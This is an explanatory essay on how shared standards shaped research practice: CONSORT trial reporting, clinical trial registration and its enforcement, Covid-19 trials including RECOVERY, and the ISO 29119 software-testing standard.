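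None of the evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had more careful editors or better-funded authors. Many of the comparisons rested on a few evaluations whose results varied widely. Three of the summary's five authors had led CONSORT since it began, which they disclosed. The results for concealment and sequence generation are large enough that some benefit seems likely, but the figure of "25 out of 27" overstates the strength of the evidence.

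### Endorsement was easy

*Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals*, a 2008 survey, put the number of endorsing journals at well over 200. Turner and colleagues counted more than 600 four years later. This appears to be a remarkable success for a voluntary standard.

Those journals had made very different commitments. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial in support, if its instructions recommended CONSORT to authors, or if it required authors to submit a completed checklist. A journal could meet the first criterion without taking any further action. The reviewers also wanted to analyze whether editors checked papers against the list, but they had too little information. They concluded that journals were "not sending a clear message" to authors.

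The *BMJ* was one of the stricter journals. From 1 January 1997 it required trial authors to submit a checklist showing the page on which they had dealt with each item, and its editors and referees used the list to assess the paper. Since 1991 it had refused to publish trials that were not truly randomised. The MRC, a research funder, used a similar checklist, so some investigators had to think about the items before their trial began.

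Altman concluded in 2015 that several hundred journals supported CONSORT but "adherence remains inadequate", with only modest improvement over nearly 20 years. He added that reporting did improve where journals put editorial resources into checking papers against the list, as a dental journal and a surgical journal had done. A completed checklist only records the author's claim that the information is in the paper, and most journals seem not to have paid anyone to check that claim.

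The flow diagram fared better than the rest of CONSORT. Few trial reports had one before 1996, but most did by 2015. This may be partly because editors can see at a glance whether a diagram is there, but have to read a paragraph on randomisation to judge whether it is adequate. Even so, Altman and Simera note that published diagrams often lack some of the numbers they should contain.

### The 2025 version

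The group revised CONSORT in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the latest version, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025) first searched for published criticisms and suggestions. They then ran a three-round survey in which 317 people rated the possible changes. Nearly 200 of them were statisticians or other specialists in research methods, 47 were journal editors and 17 were patient representatives. Thirty experts settled the details at a two-day meeting.

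The checklist now has 30 items. Authors have to say where readers can get the data and statistical code, what conflicts of interest they have, and whether patients helped to design or run the trial. They must also explain how they looked for harms, how they handled missing data, and what treatment patients actually received, which can differ a good deal from what the investigators had planned. The list also includes funding and the registration number, which the group had left off in 2001.

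CONSORT has only partly shown that it can outlive its founders. Altman died in 2018 and the revision went ahead under new leaders, but Moher and Schulz, who had led the project with him from the beginning, still helped write it. The method has spread to other groups, which have written similar lists for systematic reviews, animal experiments and software engineering. The short list of test settings that Reuel and colleagues drew up for AI evaluations is of the same kind.

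Adherence is still patchy. Hopewell and colleagues describe the reporting of trials as inadequate, though improving, and the evidence they cite concerns older versions of the checklist. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* examined 68 trials in which investigators analyse the results at planned points during the trial and may stop early. For the typical checklist item, 81% of the papers complied fully, but only about half fully described how the investigators had generated the random allocation list. *Completeness of Reporting and Intervention Description in Articles on Psychological Interventions*, a 2025 study of therapy for adolescents with curvature of the spine, found just eight randomised trials, two of which described how the allocation had been carried out. Eight trials from one small field are weak evidence about medicine in general, but they suggest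 that the checklist has had little influence in some specialties.

### A complete report of a bad trial

A paper can satisfy every item on the CONSORT checklist and still describe a bad trial. For example, investigators can fully report a flawed allocation method by writing that they alternated patients between treatments and that the doctors always knew which treatment came next. An editor in a hurry could easily take a completed checklist as a sign that the trial was good.

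Hopewell and colleagues reply that CONSORT "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". Its purpose is to let readers find the faults for themselves. This is a good answer and fits what happened in Ottawa, where the group abandoned a quality scale because nobody could score a trial from such poor papers. In 1996 Altman also thought that CONSORT might improve the trials themselves, because investigators who knew they would have to describe their methods might choose better ones. That is a reasonable expectation, but the studies of CONSORT measured the reporting in papers, not how well the trials had been run.

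The reply does not help with a paper that is complete but wrong. Investigators can write "sealed, opaque envelopes" in good faith without knowing that someone took the envelopes to the radiology department to read the assignments inside. They can also measure ten outcomes, pick the one that favours the drug, and present it as the one they had planned to measure. In 1996 readers usually had only the paper itself to check this against. Journal editors later responded by requiring investigators to register their trials before enrolling the first patient.

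## Trial registration: journal editors impose a rule

A trial registry is a public database in which investigators describe a trial before they enrol the first patient. They specify the treatment they are testing, the patients they will study, and the main outcome they will measure. Unlike a reporting checklist, a registry also records trials that investigators never write up.

### Twenty trials of a useless drug

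Suppose a new painkiller does nothing, and about half of patients feel better within a week whatever they take. Twenty teams each give the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. By the usual convention, a difference between two groups is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20. On average, then, one of the twenty trials will have a significant result even though the drug is useless. Say 65 patients in that trial improve on the drug and 50 on the placebo.

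That team publishes its result, while the other nineteen find nothing they think is worth writing up. A doctor who searches the journals finds one trial, properly run and honestly reported, in which the drug worked. Across all twenty trials, 1,005 of 2,000 patients improved on the drug and 1,000 of 2,000 on the placebo, but the doctor has no way to know this. *Publication bias* is the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often than others, and it can occur without anyone lying.

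A single team can produce the same illusion by measuring twenty outcomes, such as pain, sleep and mood. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A team that planned to judge the drug by pain but presents sleep as the main result, without disclosing the change, has engaged in *outcome switching*.

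Registration exposes both unpublished trials and changed outcomes. A reader who finds twenty trials in the registry but only one paper knows that nineteen are missing and whom to ask about them. If the team registered pain as its *primary outcome*, the one by which it would judge the drug, the reader can also see that the paper reports something else. But the registry entry does not show what the missing trials found, and somebody has to compare the entry with the paper to notice a changed outcome.

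Publication bias has been observed in practice. *Publication bias: the problem that won't go away* combined four investigations that had followed 997 studies from the start. Among the 200 randomised trials, the odds of publication were almost nine times as high for those with significant results, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40. In every case where a study went unpublished, the investigators were responsible, not the journals.

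### Two decades of argument

The Australian cancer researcher John Simes proposed an international registry in 1986. *Publication bias: the case for an international registry of clinical trials* (Simes, 1986) showed that conclusions about ovarian cancer treatments changed when unpublished trials were included.

Thirteen years later, campaigners were still arguing for registration. *Registering clinical trials*, a 1999 article in the *BMJ*, describes a trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, that went unreported for over a decade, although the data suggested that the drug increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack. Doctors went on prescribing drugs of the same class, which, according to the article, shortened the lives of up to 70,000 Americans a year. That is an upper estimate for the whole class, and one small trial might not have stopped doctors from prescribing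 these drugs. The case was still a strong argument for registration, but most investigators continued to run trials without registering them.

Congress had already passed the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, which required investigators to register trials of whether drugs worked against serious or life-threatening conditions, if the trials came under an application to the FDA to test a new drug. The National Library of Medicine opened a registry for them, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA checked the trials due for registration between May and July 2004 and found that drug companies had registered only 66% of those they had to, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had registered 95%.

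Companies could also register a trial without identifying the drug. The 1997 law required them to name the treatment but did not say how informative the name had to be. In May 2005, Merck's entries for 120 of its 132 drug trials used terms too vague to identify the drug, such as "investigational drug".

### The editors' rule of 2004

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had concealed trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in children and teenagers. These trials had allegedly failed to show a benefit and suggested a risk of suicidal behaviour. The case made an abstract statistical complaint easy for the public to understand. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Deborah Zarin of the National Library of Medicine recalled that experts had long called for registries, but that the public grasped their importance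 only after the outcry over Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. Vioxx could not have influenced the editors' decision much, since Merck withdrew it three weeks after they announced their rule.

In September 2004, *Clinical Trial Registration*, a statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), announced that the committee's 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The journals included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005. Early studies of a drug's toxicity were exempt.

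The editors also required the registry to be free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register, and run by a non-profit organisation that checked the data. Each entry had to define the primary and secondary outcomes and state the hypothesis, the target number of patients and the source of funding. As far as the editors knew, only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) noted that the drug industry's trade association was about to launch its own database on 1 October.

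An editor who imposed such a rule alone would have risked losing good papers to a rival journal. Acting together removed most of that risk, because investigators had few equally prestigious journals left in which to publish an important trial.

The threat to refuse papers works even against investigators who weren't submitting papers on their failed trials, because the rule requires registration before a trial starts. At that point, nobody knows whether the trial will be the one success or one of the nineteen failures. A company that wants to keep open the chance of publishing in *The Lancet* therefore has to register all twenty, and by the time it knows which ones failed, their entries are public.

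### The rush to register

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counts the registry's entries before and after the 13 September deadline. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, with most of the increase in the weeks around the deadline. Among trials that tested a treatment, the increase varied greatly by who had registered them.

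| Registered by | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, including NIH | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The editors almost certainly caused this increase. Of the trials that companies added between May and October, 45% were ones that the 1997 law did not require them to register, compared with 4% of the company trials in the registry in May. More than half of the universities and other non-commercial organisations registering trials by October were outside the United States, where the journals had influence over them but Congress had little.

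Merck also cleaned up its old entries, and by October only one of its 184 was vague. But the companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of their new entries, which the registry's software allowed even though the editors required the information. Pfizer supplied it for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Even a completed field could be useless. Of the entries that Zarin and colleagues graded from the ten largest drug companies, 17% were vague. These companies had endorsed the rule without accepting the part that constrained them most, since an investigator who has not named a primary outcome cannot be caught switching it.

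Many of the 2005 entries were for trials already in progress. The editors could hardly have required earlier registration for these trials, but an investigator who registered one partway through could have chosen its outcomes after seeing some of the data.

Registration nevertheless quickly became routine. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) recalled in *Update on Trials Registration* that the policy had caused "much angst" among investigators and sponsors, who expected paperwork and feared helping their competitors. By April 2007 ClinicalTrials.gov held over 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week. Scores of other journals had adopted the rule. The ICMJE then extended the rule to the early studies it had exempted, and began accepting other registries that met the World Health Organization's criteria.

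### The 2007 law and its missing fines

Congress then passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. According to Zarin (2016), its registration requirements reflected experience with both the 1997 law and the editors' policy. The Act went further than the editors by requiring sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. If the Act had covered the nineteen failed teams, doctors could have looked up their results.

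The editors could not easily have enforced this themselves. A sponsor needs a journal's goodwill when a trial has succeeded, but the sponsor of a failed trial may never want to publish it and so has nothing to lose by ignoring an editor. Only the government could penalise that sponsor. But sponsors disagreed about which trials the Act covered, and the government did not publish the final rule settling this until 2016. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018, and sponsors who missed the deadline faced fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

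In September 2019 a team at Oxford checked all 4,209 trials that, according to public data, should have reported results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results*, found that sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them, or 40.9%. The share was 63.8% when late results were included. Companies did better than universities, and experienced sponsors did much better than those with few trials. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31.4% of the trials it sponsored.

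The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allowed, so some of these sponsors were only a little late. But the monthly figures had stopped improving by mid-2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no record of it collecting any. An FDA official had told them that the agency preferred "voluntary compliance". The team set up a public website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each overdue trial and its sponsor and was still being updated in November 2026.

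The FDA has recently become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, though some of them may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks (FDA, 2026). Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that 29.6% of eligible studies had no results, and notes that the reminders were not formal enforcement. The comparable figure in the Oxford study was 36.2%, so reporting may have improved, but the two analyses probably selected trials differently. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

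Europe has a similar gap between law and practice. Its rules also allow fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that registries had results within three years for only 21% of public-sector trials and 69% of private ones completed in France in 2021.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

If registration stops investigators from picking their best result, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

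All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which their investigators might once have presented as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials had not set the drugs a harder test by comparing them with effective treatments more often.

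Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change, although people cite their result as proof that registration works. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and NHLBI had taken a larger part in designing the trials. The change came roughly five years before the editors' rule, so it can't be evidence for that rule in particular.

Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Those investigators registered before publishing, but most of them probably did so long after they had designed the trial and begun enrolling patients. The outcomes changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events.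 A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing a measurable number of deaths, so some of the fall in success rates may reflect outcomes that are harder to improve. Registration may well have contributed, but this study can't show how much.

### COMPare and the editors' replies

A registry prevents outcome switching only if someone compares the entry with the paper. In late 2015 the COMPare project, based at Oxford, checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks. The editors of three of them, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, had signed the 2004 statement. The team took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry if no such protocol was public. It accepted any change that the paper disclosed. If it found an undisclosed change, it sent the journal a letter for publication.

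Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes that were not labelled as new.

The figure of 58 probably overstates the problem, because leaving out one minor outcome was enough for a trial to get a letter. Much more seriously, thirteen trials, about a fifth, failed to report a planned primary outcome anywhere. Goldacre, who also worked on the Oxford compliance study, earns income from writing and speaking about the misuse of science, so he was hardly neutral. But the team published its working for every trial and knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it listed.

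The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online.

The *Annals* editors complained, reasonably, that registry entries were often vague or out of date, and said they relied mainly on the protocol. They also defended changing a poor plan, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Investigators do sometimes discover that they chose a bad measure, and COMPare did not object to changing it as long as the paper disclosed the change. But *Annals* papers disclosed only 6% of their new outcomes.

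Other replies are harder to defend. *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although they had published unplanned ones. *JAMA* said inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. *The New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could check trial outcomes themselves. That check took COMPare between one and seven hours per trial, whereas an editor can confirm in a few seconds that a paper has a registration number.

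## Covid-19 trials: what shared standards did under time pressure

When Covid-19 reached the world's hospitals in early 2020, trial specialists had already settled many of the previous 70 years' arguments about how to run trials. Investigators knew how to randomise patients and conceal the allocation, they had a checklist for reporting results, and the leading journals would reject unregistered trials. But they had only weeks to plan studies of a new disease. One British trial changed the treatment of severe Covid in under 100 days, while most other trials yielded very little information.

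Janet Woodcock led the therapeutics team of Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme for Covid vaccines and drugs. In 2020 Woodcock estimated that only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients assigned the same treatment) would produce usable evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. PharmTech (2021) reported in February that, according to Woodcock, 5% of more than 400 trials were randomised and large enough to give a statistically reliable answer.

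*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials* gives a more favorable estimate, rating 29.9% of early trials on ClinicalTrials.gov as informative. The two estimates are hard to compare because they apply different criteria to different sets of trials, but most trials failed under both.

### Hydroxychloroquine in 110 trials

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, attracted more studies than were needed. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 689 Covid trials that investigators had planned or started by 9 April 2020. Of these, 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. Across all 689 trials, the median target was 120 participants.

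Small size was a much bigger problem for the trials than lack of randomisation, which Woodcock blamed in part for their poor yield. Of the 689 trials, 76% were randomised. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates that a trial needs 906 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter, if 20% of untreated patients die.

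A trial of 120 patients has about 60 in each arm. If the drug cuts deaths by a quarter, we would expect about 12 deaths without it and 9 with it, but chance alone often produces a gap of three. Such a trial has only about a one in ten chance of detecting the benefit. Running many trials of the same drug also produces false positives, as with the twenty trials of a useless painkiller. If hydroxychloroquine did nothing and all 110 trials finished, about three would show a statistically significant benefit by luck.

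The norm that had taken hold was randomisation, which a single team could do without help. Finding 1,800 patients usually requires persuading other hospitals to join, and only 36% of the randomised trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2020 had more than one centre, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*.

In a debate over a trial of face masks, Atle Fretheim argued that underpowered studies are still valuable because researchers can combine them later. *Much ado about something* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2021) disputes this. In theory, Fretheim's argument suits hydroxychloroquine well, since 110 trials of 120 patients would add up to 13,200 patients, but only if the trials finish. A survey that ran to early July found that investigators had completed just 35 of the 689 early trials, and those 35 had 3,071 participants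 in total.

Small trials also compete with large ones for patients. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), which summarises a workshop that the FDA requested, describes early trials as often duplicative and too small. With some exceptions, fewer patients and staff were available by the time larger, better-designed trials were ready.

### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, the Randomised Evaluation of Covid-19 Therapy, began recruiting nine days after its investigators submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University led the trial, and 176 organisations in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) took part. RECOVERY drew heavily on ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial from the 1980s. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes much of ISIS-2's success to minimising the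 work of enrolling a patient, so that busy hospitals could manage it.

A doctor whose patient had confirmed or suspected Covid filled in a web form covering basic details, breathing support, other major illnesses and which of the trial's drugs the hospital had available. The doctor could exclude a drug from the random allocation if it seemed clearly necessary or clearly dangerous for that patient. A computer allocated the patient at random among the remaining treatments and usual care, and nobody could see the allocation in advance. Staff completed one more form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days. The investigators took further information from existing health service records.

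The right to rule out a drug dealt with an old objection to randomisation, that it leaves treatment to chance even when a doctor is sure what a particular patient needs. Doctors could now enrol patients in good conscience, because they only had to do so when they were unsure.

One of the first drugs in the trial was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Many treatment guidelines advised against steroids for Covid, yet doctors were giving them to as many as half of the patients in some groups. In March 2020 the investigators could not calculate how many patients they would need. The trial's steering committee later settled on at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care, without seeing how the treatments compared. The trial stopped recruiting for the drug on 8 June. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report the deaths within 28 days.

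| Breathing support at the start | Deaths on dexamethasone | Deaths on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |

After adjustment for age, dexamethasone saved about 12 of every 100 patients on ventilators and 4 of every 100 on oxygen alone. It did not help patients who needed neither, and may have harmed them. With the same overall death rates, a trial of 120 patients would on average have had about 14 deaths on the drug and 15 on usual care, a difference too small to show whether the drug worked.

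The original analysis plan did not include the age adjustment. The investigators added it after noticing that, by chance, the patients on dexamethasone were 1.1 years older on average. The adjustment makes the drug look better, since the simple ratio of the two overall death rates is 0.89 and the adjusted figure is 0.83. The COMPare project had complained about papers that changed their planned outcomes without admitting it. Horby and colleagues disclosed their change and also published the results without it, which were similar.

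The RECOVERY investigators announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine did not work, as *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* recounts. The trial had allocated hydroxychloroquine to 1,172 patients who were also eligible for dexamethasone, and that subset alone was nearly ten times the size of a typical early Covid trial. The investigators announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, and British hospitals adopted the treatment that day.

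### Agreeing on what to measure

Pooling small trials works only if they measure the same things. In *Outcomes Evaluated in Controlled Clinical Trials on the Management of COVID-19*, Mathioudakis, Fally and colleagues (2020) examined 415 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in early May 2020. They found 3,948 outcomes, and only about 64% of the trials planned to count deaths.

A *core outcome set* is a short list of outcomes that every trial of a disease should measure, at a minimum. In February 2020 three groups registered plans to write one for Covid: a World Health Organization (WHO) working group and teams in Tianjin and Beijing. A fourth group, based in Sydney, followed in March. The groups were duplicating each other's work, much as the drug trials were. But on 2 April the leaders of the first three agreed by teleconference on a shared set for adults in hospital, according to the COMET Initiative's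 *Core outcome set developers’ response to COVID-19 (April 2021)* (2021). By comparison, the rival groups behind CONSORT had taken 20 months to get from two published lists to one.

Three groups that had each listed outcomes for Covid-19 trials reached agreement by keeping the outcomes their lists had in common. All three lists included death and respiratory failure. The groups put outcomes that only some of them considered essential in a separate table.

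The WHO group's own set had three parts: the amount of virus in the patient, survival to hospital discharge or 60 days, and the WHO Clinical Progression Scale. To write it, members looked at which outcomes registered studies were already collecting, emailed a draft to expert panels and trial groups, revised it, and settled the remaining disagreements by majority vote (Marshall, 2020, *A minimal common outcome measure set for COVID-19 clinical research*).

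The scale runs from 0 for no infection to 10 for death, and the steps for severe illness depend on how much treatment the patient needs. Staff can fill it in quickly from medical records. But local practice influences the higher scores, as *Development of Evidence-Based COVID-19 Management Guidelines for Local Context* points out. A patient in a hospital with no free ventilators could score as less ill than an identical patient in a better-equipped one.

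Trials that used the same kind of scale could still differ on whether a one-point improvement counted as success. Mathioudakis and colleagues found that, among outcomes that used such scales to define success, 57.5% required an improvement of two points, 24.8% required one, and the rest gave no threshold.

In their hurry, the groups had also consulted few patients. *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* (Evangelidis, Tong and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the first three sets had involved patients or the public, and that one had asked 27 people, all in China. The Sydney-based project surveyed 9,289 people in 111 countries in 16 days, including 776 patients and family members. Patients and families rated chest pain, fatigue and muscle pain higher than health professionals did, but by half a point or less on a nine-point scale. Both gave their highest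 scores to death, respiratory failure, pneumonia and organ failure.

This suggests that the core outcomes in the hastily made sets were sensible, but it is weaker evidence about what the sets left out. Only 13 of the 590 patients in the survey had been on a ventilator, and in April 2020 nobody could know how the illness would affect people a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the trials that Mathioudakis and colleagues examined were designed to follow patients for a month or less. Another group later began developing a separate outcome set for long Covid.

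Agreement came quickly, but too late for many trials. The outcome sets appeared in print after the first wave in the northern hemisphere, according to *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*. The review of Covid guidelines that criticised the WHO scale found only 13 studies that used it to report patients' progress. RECOVERY recorded deaths and ventilation, which fitted the shared core, but did not measure the virus. The trial had started before the WHO group published, and adding a laboratory test would have made a deliberately simple trial harder to run.

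### Where the speed came from

Horby belonged to ISARIC, an international network for research on emerging infections. Horby received the WHO's alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan through the network on 31 December 2019, and by 2 January was holding daily calls with doctors there, according to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. Horby and Chinese colleagues then ran the first randomised trials of Covid treatments. ISARIC had worked on standard outcome data for epidemics in 2014, and the COMET Initiative traces part of the WHO's standard Covid form to that work.

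Britain also had the people and institutions that a trial needs. *Rapid research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how an Oxford research centre, where Landray already led a programme, helped fund RECOVERY. The drug regulator and an ethics committee both approved the trial, so its speed did not come from skipping review. Two public funders, the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health Research, supported the trial, and the institute's existing network supplied staff to help in the hospitals.

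British doctors had an obvious trial to join. *Study‐design in pandemics* identifies three main trials: PRINCIPLE for higher-risk patients outside hospital, RECOVERY for hospital patients, and REMAP-CAP for the critically ill. An editorial summarised in SPS's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* credits the NHS with making it possible to enrol thousands of patients quickly.

Shared norms cannot explain all of this, because American investigators had them too. They used the same registries and published in the same journals, and their law on drug evidence was nearly 60 years old. Yet their early trials were often small and duplicative, and smaller companies struggled to find out where their drugs were needed. American investigators probably lacked someone to direct hospitals towards a few large trials. The Reagan-Udall Foundation praises ACTIV, a partnership of government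 and industry, for later providing a central way to choose drugs and write protocols. It also recommends keeping trial networks running between emergencies so that they can switch to a new disease.

The two countries compared here also differed in other ways, including that one had a national health service while the other had many separate providers. RECOVERY's fame also depended partly on luck in the choice of drugs. If dexamethasone had failed, as hydroxychloroquine did, the trial would have been just as fast but much less famous.

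In 1946 the Medical Research Council could decide who got streptomycin. In 2020 most British hospitals had dexamethasone and any doctor could prescribe it, but only 8% of the RECOVERY trial's usual-care patients received a steroid. Doctors mostly respected the trial's comparison without anyone rationing the drug, although the guidelines against steroids must have made this easier.

### What one protocol can miss

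When a country directs its patients to one trial, that trial's designers choose the research questions for everyone. RECOVERY's 2020 comparison tested dexamethasone at only one dosage, 6 mg once a day for up to 10 days. The investigators collected no laboratory measurements that might have shown how the drug worked. The review *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* found no data from the trial on quality of life or milder side effects. It also rated the evidence on deaths as low-certainty and the trial as at high risk of bias. Those ratings seem harsh for a count of deaths among 6,425 patients. Staff knew who was taking the drug, which might have influenced decisions to use a ventilator but could hardly have influenced whether they recorded a death.

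A trial like RECOVERY can add new drugs and drop failed ones without starting again. RECOVERY enrolled only about 10% of Britain's hospital patients with Covid, leaving patients available for other trials. *Host-Based Treatments for Severe COVID-19* notes that another trial, COVID STEROID 2, compared 12 mg of dexamethasone with RECOVERY's 6 mg in 982 patients. An analysis of seven steroid trials in critically ill patients, including RECOVERY, confirmed the original finding.

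This is a good reply for drugs and doses, which another team can test later. It is less convincing for outcomes, because nobody can go back and ask the patients of spring 2020 how tired they were that summer. But every extra question on the form would have taken staff time in overcrowded hospitals, and a longer form might well have reduced enrolment and delayed the answer on dexamethasone.

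## Software testing: a standard many testers rejected and one that aviation follows

Trial specialists argued about methods for decades, but by 2020 hardly any of them disputed the case for random allocation. Software testers, who run programs to find faults, have never agreed on how far rules can govern their work. In 2014 several well-known testers campaigned against an international standard for software testing. By then, engineers who build aircraft software had followed a much more demanding standard for about thirty years.

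### From IEEE 829 to ISO 29119

In 1983 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published IEEE 829, a standard that gave formats for test documents such as test plans, test logs and fault reports. Even its last version, from 2008, did not require a team to write all of these documents, and it had no criteria for the quality of their contents. A useless test plan could follow the format, just as a bad trial can have a complete CONSORT checklist. In 1998 Britain's national standards body, BSI, published BS 7925, with one part defining testing terms and another describing techniques for testing software components.

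Many testers learned about these standards in training courses. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), founded in 2002, oversees a scheme that certifies testers who pass exams on its syllabus. In a comment on Bach's *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (2014), the tester Annie Rydholm recalled using IEEE 829 to write a test plan for a customer, as an ISTQB class had taught. The customer had asked for the plan but took no interest in it, and really wanted help with testing.

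In 2007 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on a single standard for all of software testing. None of its existing groups had much experience in the field, so it created Working Group 26, with the British consultant Stuart Reid as convenor. According to Andrew Banks' *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119*, the new standard combined and updated IEEE 829, a second IEEE standard and both parts of BS 7925. ISO published the first three parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 in 2013. The working group's website, *Welcome to the Home of Software Testing Standards*, describes them as "the only internationally-recognised and agreed standards for software testing".

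### What 29119 requires

Part 2 of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), sets out eight processes on three levels. At the top, an organisation writes and maintains a general policy for its testing. For each project, managers plan the tests, monitor progress and close the work down at the end. In the other four processes, testers design the tests, prepare the equipment and data, run the tests, and report anything that goes wrong.

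Part 3 of the standard covers test documents. A draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), lists 16 kinds, from a test policy to a "test environment readiness report". A test plan has nine headings after its overview, including stakeholders, a risk register, staffing and a schedule.

An organisation can claim conformance without doing all of this. Under the 2021 edition, it first declares which processes it will use. It can then claim *full conformance* if it carries out every required task in those processes or achieves every required outcome another way. It can also claim *tailored conformance*. Part 1, whose British edition is BSI's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), gives the example of an agile team, which develops software in short cycles and may have good reasons to skip some requirements. The team must describe what it changed and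 why, and get agreement.

This flexibility addresses some complaints about rigidity but makes the standard less informative. Two companies can claim full conformance after declaring different sets of processes, so a customer who doesn't read the declarations learns little from the claim.

### The context-driven school

The standard's main opponents belonged to the *context-driven school*, a movement of testers that took shape around 2000 and included Cem Kaner, James Bach and Michael Bolton. Its members hold that the value of any testing practice depends on the project, so there are no "best practices" that suit every project.

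A tester who has two days to check a puzzle game that its developers update every week will probably find more faults by playing it in odd ways for both days than by spending one of them on documents nobody will read. But if a pump that delivers drugs to hospital patients fails, investigators will need to know exactly what the person testing its software tried, on which version, and what happened.

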